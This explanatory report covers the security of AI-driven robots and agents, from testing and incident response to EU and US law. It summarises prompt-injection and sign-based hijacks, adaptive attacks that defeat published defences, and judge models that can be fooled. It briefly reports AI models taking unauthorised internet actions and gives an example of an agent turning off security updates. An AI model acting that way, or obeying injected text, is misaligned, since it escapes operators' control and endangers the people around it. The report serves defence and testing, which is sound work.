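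Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes PROTEA, the kitchen robot team's attempt to use a second language model to review each step of a plan in light of earlier ones. Throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it, and a limit on speed or force would not prevent that harm. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate", which makes it useful as an extra check but not a guarantee. A checker that reads language may also be open to injection itself, so it should work alongside the fixed limits and never be able to relax them.

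### Can the model itself solve the problem?

Security engineers disagree about how much to expect from better models. Those who favour containment point out that a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will fully fix this weakness. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) advise developers to assume that attackers can control an agent's model and to choose its tools accordingly. Published defences also have a poor record. At a workshop listed by Stanford (2026), Milad Nasr of Anthropic presented attacks that adapt to defences and bypass them.

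The case for better models rests partly on measured progress. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeded only about 1% of the time in its own tests of web browsing, though it considered even that a meaningful risk. A model this resistant stops most careless and copied attacks. It protects less well against an attacker who will search for the 1% that succeed, which is the kind of attacker a bank or an army has to worry about.

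A better argument for working on the model concerns machines in public places. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) presents the sign attacks as a threat to any autonomous system that reads its surroundings, and Burbano and colleagues doubt that filters or authentication can deal with them in public places. A household robot could accept orders only from the family, but a car can't know in advance every police officer and road worker whose instructions it should follow. It has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation, which a fixed limit can't do.

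The two sides are partly talking about different machines. The warehouse company knows beforehand which record may go to which customer, so it can enforce the rule in ordinary code and lose little if the model is misled. A car has no such rule for deciding whether a hand-painted "Detour" sign is genuine. Better training would help both, but the email agent can be reasonably safe without it. The car will depend on its model to choose the right road, and on its brakes and distance sensors when the model is wrong.

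## Testing, monitoring and responding to attacks

Limits on what a model can do help only if they work in the finished system. A model that resists every malicious sign may still run on a robot whose service port has a default password. The owner has to test the whole machine by attacking it before release, then keep monitoring it, because testing will miss some flaws.

### The order of tests before release

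Cheap tests should come first, so that expensive testers don't spend their time on simple mistakes. For the invented company's warehouse robots, a sensible order is:

1. Compare the bill of materials with published CVEs, and look for default passwords and services that need no login.
2. Send thousands of damaged, overlong or out-of-order messages to every interface and record any crash or unexpected movement. Engineers call this fuzzing.
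3. Attack a simulated robot.
4. Red-team a real one, which means attacking it with permission.
5. Repeat the tests after every change to the model or firmware.

Fuzzing would have had a good chance of finding the overlong Wi-Fi setting that overwrote memory on Unitree's G1. It would probably have missed the absent ownership check in Unitree's cloud, because the cloud returned a normal response to a normal request from someone who didn't own the robot. The two-account test for cloud services is better for finding that kind of flaw. During fuzzing, the robot should be on a stand with its wheels off the floor.

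A simulator can run 3,000 attacks overnight, including ones that are too dangerous to try near people, but its results can overstate or understate a weakness. The camouflage pattern that hid a scale vehicle worked less well in reality than in simulation. A simulator with clean lenses and perfect radio reception can also miss a weakness. Failures in simulation are therefore worth investigating, and a system that passes still needs to be tested on hardware.

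Testers working on real hardware need written permission listing the robots, accounts and hours they may use. The manufacturer must also agree if its cloud serves other customers. One person should stand by the physical stop button throughout the test. The testers should also get the design documents, because they may have two weeks, while an attacker can buy the same robot and study it for a year.

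Repeating the tests is harder when the supplier can change the model remotely, as with Spot's gauge-reading service. A customer can detect such changes by submitting the same set of test photographs every day. After a firmware update, the company should confirm that old flaws have not returned and that the middleware still rejects unauthenticated programs.

### Why good results can mislead

A defence can score well because its designers already knew the attacks used in the test. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much difference this makes. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that CaMeL's designers also used. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version.

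Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks and measured them on held-out tasks, so that the results would not just reflect fitting to the test. The strongest baseline attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings for which nobody had designed them. The model is now old, but the gap suggests that tests using only published attacks can underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

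Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one repeatedly, revising their input after each attempt based on how close it had come to working. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. For one defence, which trained a model to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

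Some of these attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as a large computing budget or access to a filter's confidence score. But hiding a defence's design does not help much. The automated attack beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while more than 500 human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

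Tests can also be graded incorrectly. Many use another model to judge whether an attack worked, but Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be fooled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. For a robot, motor records are better evidence of dangerous behavior than a model's assessment.

About a year after its first tests, CAISI helped to analyse a much larger public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Failure rates differed sharply, and the more capable models were not always safer, so it is worth comparing models before choosing one. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A company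 with little money for testing should therefore start with attacks that have beaten a resistant model.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt really has a probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

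The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. If resetting a real robot takes ten minutes, 300 attempts need 50 hours and 3,000 need 500, so most attempts are run in simulation.

As with the attacker who sends 100 emails, repeated tries add up. An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 25 independent tries with a probability of:

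1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

When CAISI tried each of five hijacking tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have been close to 100% if every task had had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, but some tasks were harder than others. Attackers often managed to run a malicious program but rarely to steal a large amount of data, which would do great harm. A useful test report therefore gives a result for each kind of harm, along with the number of tries and what the attackers knew.

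The weakest assumption in both calculations is that the trials are independent. Showing a robot the same sign 300 times in the same corridor is closer to one trial than to 300. The 1% bound also covers only attacks like those in the test, so a defence that blocks 300 known attacks may still fail against a new kind.

### Choosing which flaws to fix first

Once the robots are in service, attackers look for the same mistakes that testers do. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its annual report published in November 2026, found that AI makes attacks easier, faster and cheaper. But 88% of incidents at large organisations still began in one of four familiar ways: through public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote services.

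Later that month the NCSC issued advice about free tools such as ARTEX, in which AI agents probe a target with little human help. The tools began as aids for legitimate testers, and they mostly exploit leaked or default passwords, weak APIs and configuration mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that weaknesses that went unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. The warehouse company should therefore close exposed services and replace default passwords before working through a long list of patches.

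The list of publicly known vulnerabilities (CVEs) has become very long. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of these vulnerabilities.

Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) explains that VulnCheck calculates that percentage by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Google counted only flaws disclosed in 2026 that it had seen attackers use, and got 0.23%, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Both figures will miss attacks that nobody has noticed. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's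 list for the first half of the year were in website software, so neither percentage is a good estimate for robots.

Both counts still support sorting flaws by more than their severity scores. Suppose 500 new CVEs match the company's bill of materials. At 1.4%, attackers would be using about seven of them. For each flaw, the company should ask whether attackers are already exploiting it, whether a stranger can reach it, and what it would let them do:

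| Flaw | Response |
|---|---|
| Attackers use it, and strangers can reach it | Patch within about three days, or disconnect the service |
| No known attacks, but a stranger could drive a robot near people | Treat as equally urgent |
| Attackers use it, but only a trusted machine can reach it | Check that the barrier works, then patch in the next batch |
| No known attacks, and little effect on the robot | Wait for the next scheduled release |

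The three-day figure comes from a directive by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that Garrity cites for the most dangerous cases. The second row matters because robots are rarely targeted, and a flaw may be missing from the list of exploited flaws only because nobody is watching for attacks on that robot model.

Patching quickly is not always enough. Of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, 23% were already in use by the day they were published. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators. The first attempt to exploit them came 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so the owners' only real protection was to keep it off the internet until they could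 replace it.

A rushed patch can also disable the fleet. The company could turn off the vulnerable service immediately, test the patch for one day and then install it in batches, instead of waiting several days after updating two parked robots.

### Logs and warning signs

Investigators can only reconstruct an attack from records that somebody decided to keep. For each robot, these should include:

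- every command, with the account and controller that sent it
- the firmware and model versions in use
- what the model requested, and which requests the movement limits refused
- logins, new pairings and attempted updates
- disagreements between sensors, memory errors and unexplained restarts

For an AI agent, the log should link each tool call to the documents the agent had just read, so that investigators can find the one that contained the malicious instruction. Robots and agents should send their logs to a separate server where they can add entries but not delete them. Otherwise an attacker with root access can erase the evidence.

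Pictures take up much more space than commands. A robot that saves a 200-kilobyte photograph every second for 20 hours produces 14.4 gigabytes a day, and 200 robots produce nearly 2.9 terabytes. Each robot could instead hold the last ten minutes of photographs, about 120 megabytes, and save them permanently only when an alarm sounds. This also stores fewer pictures of employees, but the pictures of any attack that raises no alarm will be lost.

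The pattern of failures helps to distinguish an attack from a fault:

| What staff notice | More like a fault | More like an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong positions | One robot, wherever it goes | Different robots at the same spot |
| A robot goes offline | It was in a place with weak reception | It had just joined an unknown network |
| Many robots stop together | An update or cloud outage came first | A login from a new location came first |
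| Strange choices by the model | They continue in an ordinary scene | They occur only near a particular sign or object |

None of these signs is proof, because a new glass wall can confuse every robot that passes it, and an attacker may have caused the cloud outage. For a clearer signal, the NCSC recommends placing a tripwire where no legitimate user would go. For example, the company could store a fake administrator password on each robot. No program uses it, so any attempt to log in with it almost certainly means that somebody has read the robot's files.

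### Who may stop a fleet

In August 2026, after AI models under test had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, the NCSC warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. It advises organisations that use agents to keep a way to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A remote stop can prevent an attack on one robot from spreading to a fleet of 200. But anyone who steals access to it can halt the whole fleet, and stopping a robot is sometimes dangerous.

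An outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan showed how dangerous it can be for driverless cars to stop in traffic. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in the road. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of a fast ring road. Police reported no injuries and blamed a system malfunction. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars had lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were, and that other vehicles ran into several of them from behind. There is no evidence of an attack, but anyone able to cut that connection might have caused the same result.

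The right safe state depends on the machine and on what it is doing:

| Machine | Danger of stopping at once | Usually safer |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a fast road | Traffic hits it from behind | Leave the lane and park |
| Drone | It falls | Land on clear ground without relying on suspect satellite signals |
| Legged robot | It collapses when the motors lose power | Sit down, then cut the power |
| Arm holding a heavy box | It drops the box | Lock the joints and keep its grip |
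| AI agent making a payment | The payment is left half finished | Block new actions, then complete or cancel this one |

The machine has to be able to reach its safe state without help from the cloud. A draft Chinese national standard would require this of self-driving vehicles, according to 凤凰网科技. Remote staff can't always help. When a power cut in December 2025 disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent the company's staff more requests for confirmation than they could handle. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

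An attacker who controls a robot's software can make it ignore a request to park, so staff may have to use the emergency stop. This cuts power to the motors and may make the robot fall, so staff should use it only when letting the robot keep moving is more dangerous than a fall.

Deciding who may order a stop involves a similar trade-off. If an attack spreads to another robot every minute, spending 15 minutes waking a second manager for approval could let it reach 15 more robots. But if one employee can halt the fleet indefinitely, so can anyone who steals that employee's password. The warehouse company could let any shift supervisor pause all the robots for ten minutes and require a second person to extend the pause. The stop command should have its own key, which can't be used to steer or restart the robots.

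New California rules let local emergency officials order driverless vehicles out of an area. Automotive Fleet reports that the manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Manufacturers need a quick way to verify these orders, because a criminal could use a false one to clear a street of driverless vehicles.

Some responses are safe enough to automate. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the NCSC's advice to rank defensive actions by the harm they could do and automate the least risky first. Alerting a supervisor is a good first candidate. Slowing one robot or blocking its account might come next, but a person should decide whether to halt all 200 robots.

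### From alarm to disclosure

Suppose somebody tries to log in at 2:10 a.m. with the fake password stored on robot 41. The supervisor pauses the fleet, checks whether any other robot shows the same sign, and sends an employee to press robot 41's stop button. The button cuts power to the motors but leaves the computer running, because switching it off would erase any program the attacker had kept only in memory.

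Next, the company isolates robot 41. It blocks the robot's certificate so the cloud rejects its messages, and cuts its network connection at the firewall. Neither step affects Bluetooth, which Laflamme used to spread an attack from one G1 to another, so an employee also wheels the robot well away from the rest. If the other robots look normal, they can go back to work behind their fences, but the one in the loading bay should wait.

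An investigator then copies the robot's memory, followed by its storage, and records a hash of each copy to show later that nobody has altered it. The company suspends the automatic deletion of logs and asks the manufacturer for its cloud records. These records are much easier to get quickly if the purchase contract requires the manufacturer to provide them.

Suppose the records show that the attacker entered through a diagnostic service added in last month's firmware. The company could remove that service by going back to the previous version, if rollback protection allows it and that version has no serious flaw of its own. It should reinstall the firmware, model and settings from a clean copy held elsewhere, since the attacker may have changed all three. It must also replace every key and password the robot held, because an attacker who has copied them could return whichever firmware the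 robot runs. The company must then search the other 199 robots for traces of the attacker too.

A trial period without incidents is poor evidence that the repair has worked. If two repaired robots run for 100 hours each without an incident, the upper bound from the earlier calculation is still about 1.5 incidents per 100 hours. The whole fleet may have had only one incident in 120,000 hours, so 200 hours without one would be likely even if the flaw were still there. Repeating the original attack on an isolated robot is a much better test. If the attack and some variations on it fail, the company can return the robots to service in small groups, starting behind the fences.

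The company should report the flaw privately to the manufacturer as soon as it has evidence, even if it is still investigating, because other customers may be exposed and some legal reporting deadlines start early. It should also tell the people whose pictures or data the attacker may have taken. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer should request a CVE and publish the affected versions, the missing check and the signs of a break-in, but it can leave out the working attack.

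Baidu's robotaxis returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August 2026, about four months after the outage. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in early September that Baidu had still not published the exact cause or what it had changed, so other companies could not check whether their own cars had the same weakness.

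## What official guidance and the law require

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer with connected products on the EU market has had 24 hours to warn the authorities once it knows that attackers are exploiting a flaw in them. Few other security rules for autonomous systems are as definite. Most official documents on the subject are only advice, some are still drafts, and the EU's rules on attacks against AI models don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. This was the position in early December 2026:

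| Document | Status | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance on AI agents | Final, voluntary | Developers, vendors and operators of agents |
| Principles for AI in operational technology | Final, voluntary | Operators of industrial equipment |
| Singapore's addendum on agents | Voluntary | Owners of agents |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Any organisation |
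| NIST's control overlays | A concept paper and one outline | Users and developers of AI systems |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published standard, voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published standard, voluntary in itself | Carmakers and their suppliers |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU and Great Britain, among others | Vehicle manufacturers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties binding now, most others from 11 December 2027 | Makers of connected products |
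| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Makers of high-risk AI systems |

### Advice on AI agents

The fullest official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian agency wrote it with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts the risks into five groups:

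- **Privilege:** a purchasing agent has broad access to payments and contracts, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool inherits all of it.
- **Design and configuration:** an agent checks permissions only when it starts, so it keeps acting on one that it should have lost.
- **Behaviour:** an agent with orders to keep a server running turns off security updates because they cause restarts.
- **Structure:** one agent makes a mistake, and others that trust its output spread it.
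- **Accountability:** several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can tell from the logs which one caused it.

Much of the advice matches the defences for the warehouse company's email agent, such as a separate identity, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. The agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. They also want each operator to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and deny access to any not listed. That comparison would reveal an assistant that an employee set up for a trial and forgot.

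The document makes more than 100 recommendations without ranking them, which is a problem for a company with one security engineer. A useful starting point is the agencies' main message, summarized in CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, that agents don't need a new security discipline and companies should bring them under the controls they already have. Some recommendations are also weaker than others. For example, having a second agent check the first one's tasks gives less protection than giving the first agent narrow permissions.

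The strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out letting a language model steer a delivery robot among pedestrians. The agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations either ignore the advice or disagree about what counts as low risk. But the reason for the advice is sound. The agencies consider current methods of evaluating agents so immature that gaps in them can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". CAISI's hijacking tests, in which new attacks did far better than known ones, support that view.

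For operational technology, meaning the computers that control industrial equipment such as pumps and conveyor belts, the agencies refer operators to separate principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. Under these principles, operators should understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefit justifies those risks, make somebody responsible for it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. The principles suit a warehouse robot better than the agent guidance does, though they include no test that the robot has to pass.

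Singapore's 2026 addendum on agents supplements the country's voluntary guidelines for securing AI systems. It recommends that owners map an agent's workflow and choose controls for the risks at each step, much as they would in threat modeling.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that grew out of a British code of practice, contains requirements an auditor can check one by one. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. No law requires companies to follow it, and following it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. A standard can provide that proof only if the EU lists it in its Official Journal.

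### NIST's drafts and the change from "AI" to "SI"

American companies often look to NIST, but its main guidance on AI security is unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, resisting attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May, and the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

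The second project is a set of control overlays. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and an overlay selects and adapts those that suit one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. So far NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an outline of the overlay for predictive models, in January 2026. None of the five is specifically about robots. The maker of a delivery robot would probably start with the predictive overlay, since the model that detects pedestrians is a predictive model, and look elsewhere for guidance on the motors and brakes.

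Both projects have recently changed their names. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST accordingly renamed the overlays from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies and that agencies don't have to revise older documents. The security advice therefore hasn't changed, but a company that searches for updates or cites these documents in a contract should use both names.

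Private companies don't have to follow NIST's documents unless a contract requires it. A US government agency that buys robots may well include controls from NIST's SP 800-53 in the purchase contract, and the manufacturer then has to show how it meets them.

### The EU's 24-hour clock

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. For a robot, that includes the phone app and the cloud functions that the manufacturer supplies and the robot needs to work.

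Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that somebody has used against a system without its owner's permission, and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A break-in on the server that distributes a robot's updates would count as a severe incident even before any customer had installed anything harmful.

Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw doesn't have to be reported if there is no evidence of malicious use. Laflamme's discovery of the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's G1 would therefore not have required a report on its own, however serious the flaws were. The EU's reports will show which flaws attackers use, but they won't list every dangerous one.

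The clock starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that a reportable event has happened. Suppose a customer calls at 10 a.m. on a Monday to say that a stranger is steering its delivery robots, and engineers confirm at 4 p.m. that an attacker is exploiting a flaw. The manufacturer then has these deadlines:

1. By 4 p.m. on Tuesday, it sends an early warning that names the EU countries where it knows the robot is on sale.
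2. By 4 p.m. on Thursday, it sends a notification with an initial assessment, what it has done so far and what customers can do.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report.

It must also inform the affected customers. According to ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the second notification.

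A manufacturer that never produces a fix or workaround never reaches the third deadline, and until December 2027 the Act doesn't oblige anyone to repair a flaw. This weakness is a concern for robots because the Robotic Hacking Community could confirm a fix for only about half of the robot flaws in its database.

Manufacturers file their reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the first version has no API, so manufacturers have to enter each notification by hand. The manufacturer must also address it to the right national response team, generally the one in the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. If it picks the wrong one, it may have to file again. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) found no official list of factors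 for deciding which country that is, and suggests that it will usually be where the engineers work rather than where the head office is. The manufacturer should work out which team to notify, and register the people who will file, before it has an attack to report.

The reporting duty covers products already on sale. The Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, and Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that they reach products sold before then only if someone substantially modifies them. From that date, manufacturers must:

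- sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings
- provide security updates for a support period, usually of at least five years
- keep a software bill of materials and give researchers a way to report flaws
- test the product's security regularly
- keep the technical documentation for at least ten years.

The warehouse company's existing 200 robots would probably never gain these protections, so the company has to secure a promise of updates in its contract. A company about to replace its fleet might have a reason to wait, since the full Act would cover robots sold later.

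Organisations that support open-source software also have a later start date and will have to report from December 2027, according to Help Net Security. They may include those that support the middleware used in many robots.

### The AI Act and machines

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the closest European law comes to a rule about attacks on models. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but its wording on inputs designed to make a model make a mistake probably covers it. Manufacturers must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to their judgement.

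The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, which were due to start in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards, so companies shouldn't plan for another delay. Article 15 would apply from December 2027 to an agent that ranks job applications and might obey invisible text in a CV, but probably never to one that answers customers' questions about late deliveries, because that isn't a high-risk use.

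A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A medical device first sold in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2032 with no duty to comply with Article 15, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. The rule spares manufacturers from redesigning finished products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improvements large enough to count as a significant change.

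The same law changed the rules for robots, most of which count as machinery. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The Commission has to carry over Article 15, along with the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. These duties all fall on the manufacturer. The Commission doesn't have to carry over the AI Act's duties for companies that use high-risk systems, so the operator of a robot may end up with fewer obligations than a company that uses AI to recruit staff.

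Even then, the new requirements will cover only some robots. One condition is that the AI is a safety component, meaning it is meant to prevent or reduce a danger, or its failure would endanger people or property. A model that detects pedestrians so that the robot can stop meets this test, but one that picks the quickest route generally wouldn't. If a simple distance sensor can stop the robot whatever the model does, the manufacturer could argue that nobody is endangered if the model fails. That would give manufacturers a welcome reason to fit such sensors, but they shouldn't rely on the argument before the Commission has written the rules.

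Robots will have some legal protection before 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, though it doesn't specifically mention attacks on trained models.

### Cars, vans and pavement robots

Road vehicles have had binding cybersecurity rules for longer. Regulation 155 from UNECE, the UN commission that maintains international vehicle regulations, applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and lighter vehicles such as motorcycles if they have at least one electronic control unit. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

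A manufacturer needs two approvals. The first is a certificate for its cyber security management system, which covers its processes for finding risks and for monitoring and responding to attacks across all its vehicles. The second is approval of each vehicle type, for which it must show how it assessed and reduced that design's risks. The authority or its technical service also tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle.

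ISO/SAE 21434, the standard whose threat analysis rates harm and feasibility, isn't compulsory. But the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, writes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard. Most carmakers therefore have good reason to use the standard's documents as evidence.

Vehicles under the EU's type-approval law are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act. Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* attributes the exemption to the cybersecurity rules that already cover those vehicles. A driverless delivery van therefore comes under Regulation 155, while a small robot that uses the pavement normally comes under the Cyber Resilience Act. Machines between the two are harder to classify. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records a British proposal in July on approvals for vehicle types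 outside the scope of Regulation 155, and regulators will vote in March 2027 on a text clarifying that scope. The maker of a robot that shares the road with cars should ask an approval authority which rules apply before finishing the design.

### One delivery robot in Europe and America

Suppose a European manufacturer sells a pavement robot in several EU countries, and an American delivery company runs 50 of these robots in a US city. Each robot uses a trained model to detect pedestrians and stop for them.

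The United States has no general federal law that sets cybersecurity requirements for such a robot, and it doesn't apply Regulation 155. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, concerns advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists tasks from the order, but they are for federal agencies, such as prioritising the security of defence systems. State laws fill part of the gap. California, for example, requires connected devices sold there to have reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to from outside its local network must have a unique password or make the owner set a new one. Such a law is meant to prevent faults like the root password that Yarbo's mowers shared. Every state also has a law requiring that people be told when their personal data is stolen.

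| Rule | Whom it binds | From when | What to keep on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturer | Now | When it learned of the attack and how, copies of reports, countries where it sells the robot |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Manufacturer | Robots sold from 11 December 2027 | Risk assessment, test results, software bill of materials, support period |
| Machinery Regulation, general rules | Manufacturer | January 2027 | Technical file, including protection of the control system |
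| Machinery Regulation, AI requirements | Manufacturer | Due by 2 August 2028 | Probably evidence on attacks against the model, logs and a monitoring plan |
| UN Regulation 155 | Neither, unless the robot needs approval as a road vehicle | – | Management system certificate, threat analysis and tests |
| California's device law | Manufacturer, if the robot is sold there | Now | Evidence of unique passwords and other security features |
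| US state laws on data breaches | Mainly the operator | Now | What personal data the robots hold, and whom it told about a theft |
| Six-agency guidance, NIST and ETSI documents | Neither, unless a contract requires them | – | Inventory, permissions, approvals and logs |

An attack in America could still trigger the manufacturer's reporting deadline in Europe, because the duty to report covers flaws in the product wherever they are exploited. But the EU law does not require the American operator to tell the manufacturer, so the purchase contract should require each side to alert the other within hours.

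The table would look different for an operator in the EU. A courier company of medium size or larger may fall under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, which has its own 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines. After one attack, the manufacturer might have to report on the product and the courier on its service. If people's data leaked, the courier would also need to notify the data protection authority.

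An operator can also take on a manufacturer's duties without meaning to. If it retrains the pedestrian model and resells the robots in the EU, regulators may treat that as a substantial modification, which would make the operator responsible for the modified product. A workshop has a similar problem with spare parts, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts identical replacements but not a redesigned circuit board.

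The manufacturer can keep one file for all the rules, because the inventory, threat model, test results and update records can support several of them. The file needs an index showing which document covers which requirement. Most of the file is voluntary for the American operator, but the operator will need the inventory and logs if somebody takes over a robot.

### Do common rules make machines safer?

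Supporters of common rules can point out that most known faults are ordinary, such as Unitree's shared keys and the Vision 60's open control page. Buyers can't see whether a robot has its own key, so a manufacturer that pays for unique keys gets little reward and may lose sales to a cheaper rival. A legal minimum makes both companies bear the cost. Shared reporting could also warn other countries when one is attacked, and ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, argues that it will make the whole European market more resilient. In GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Kevin Walsh of the US Government Accountability Office makes a related argument that guardrails for AI agents are urgent because defenders will need agents as fast as the attackers'.

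Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and bought time. The European Union itself gave possible overlap with other rules as its reason for moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. Manufacturers can also use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to help show that a high-risk product meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. These measures reduce duplicate work, but a manufacturer now has to follow several laws that apply from different dates, and the most important text for its robots doesn't exist yet.

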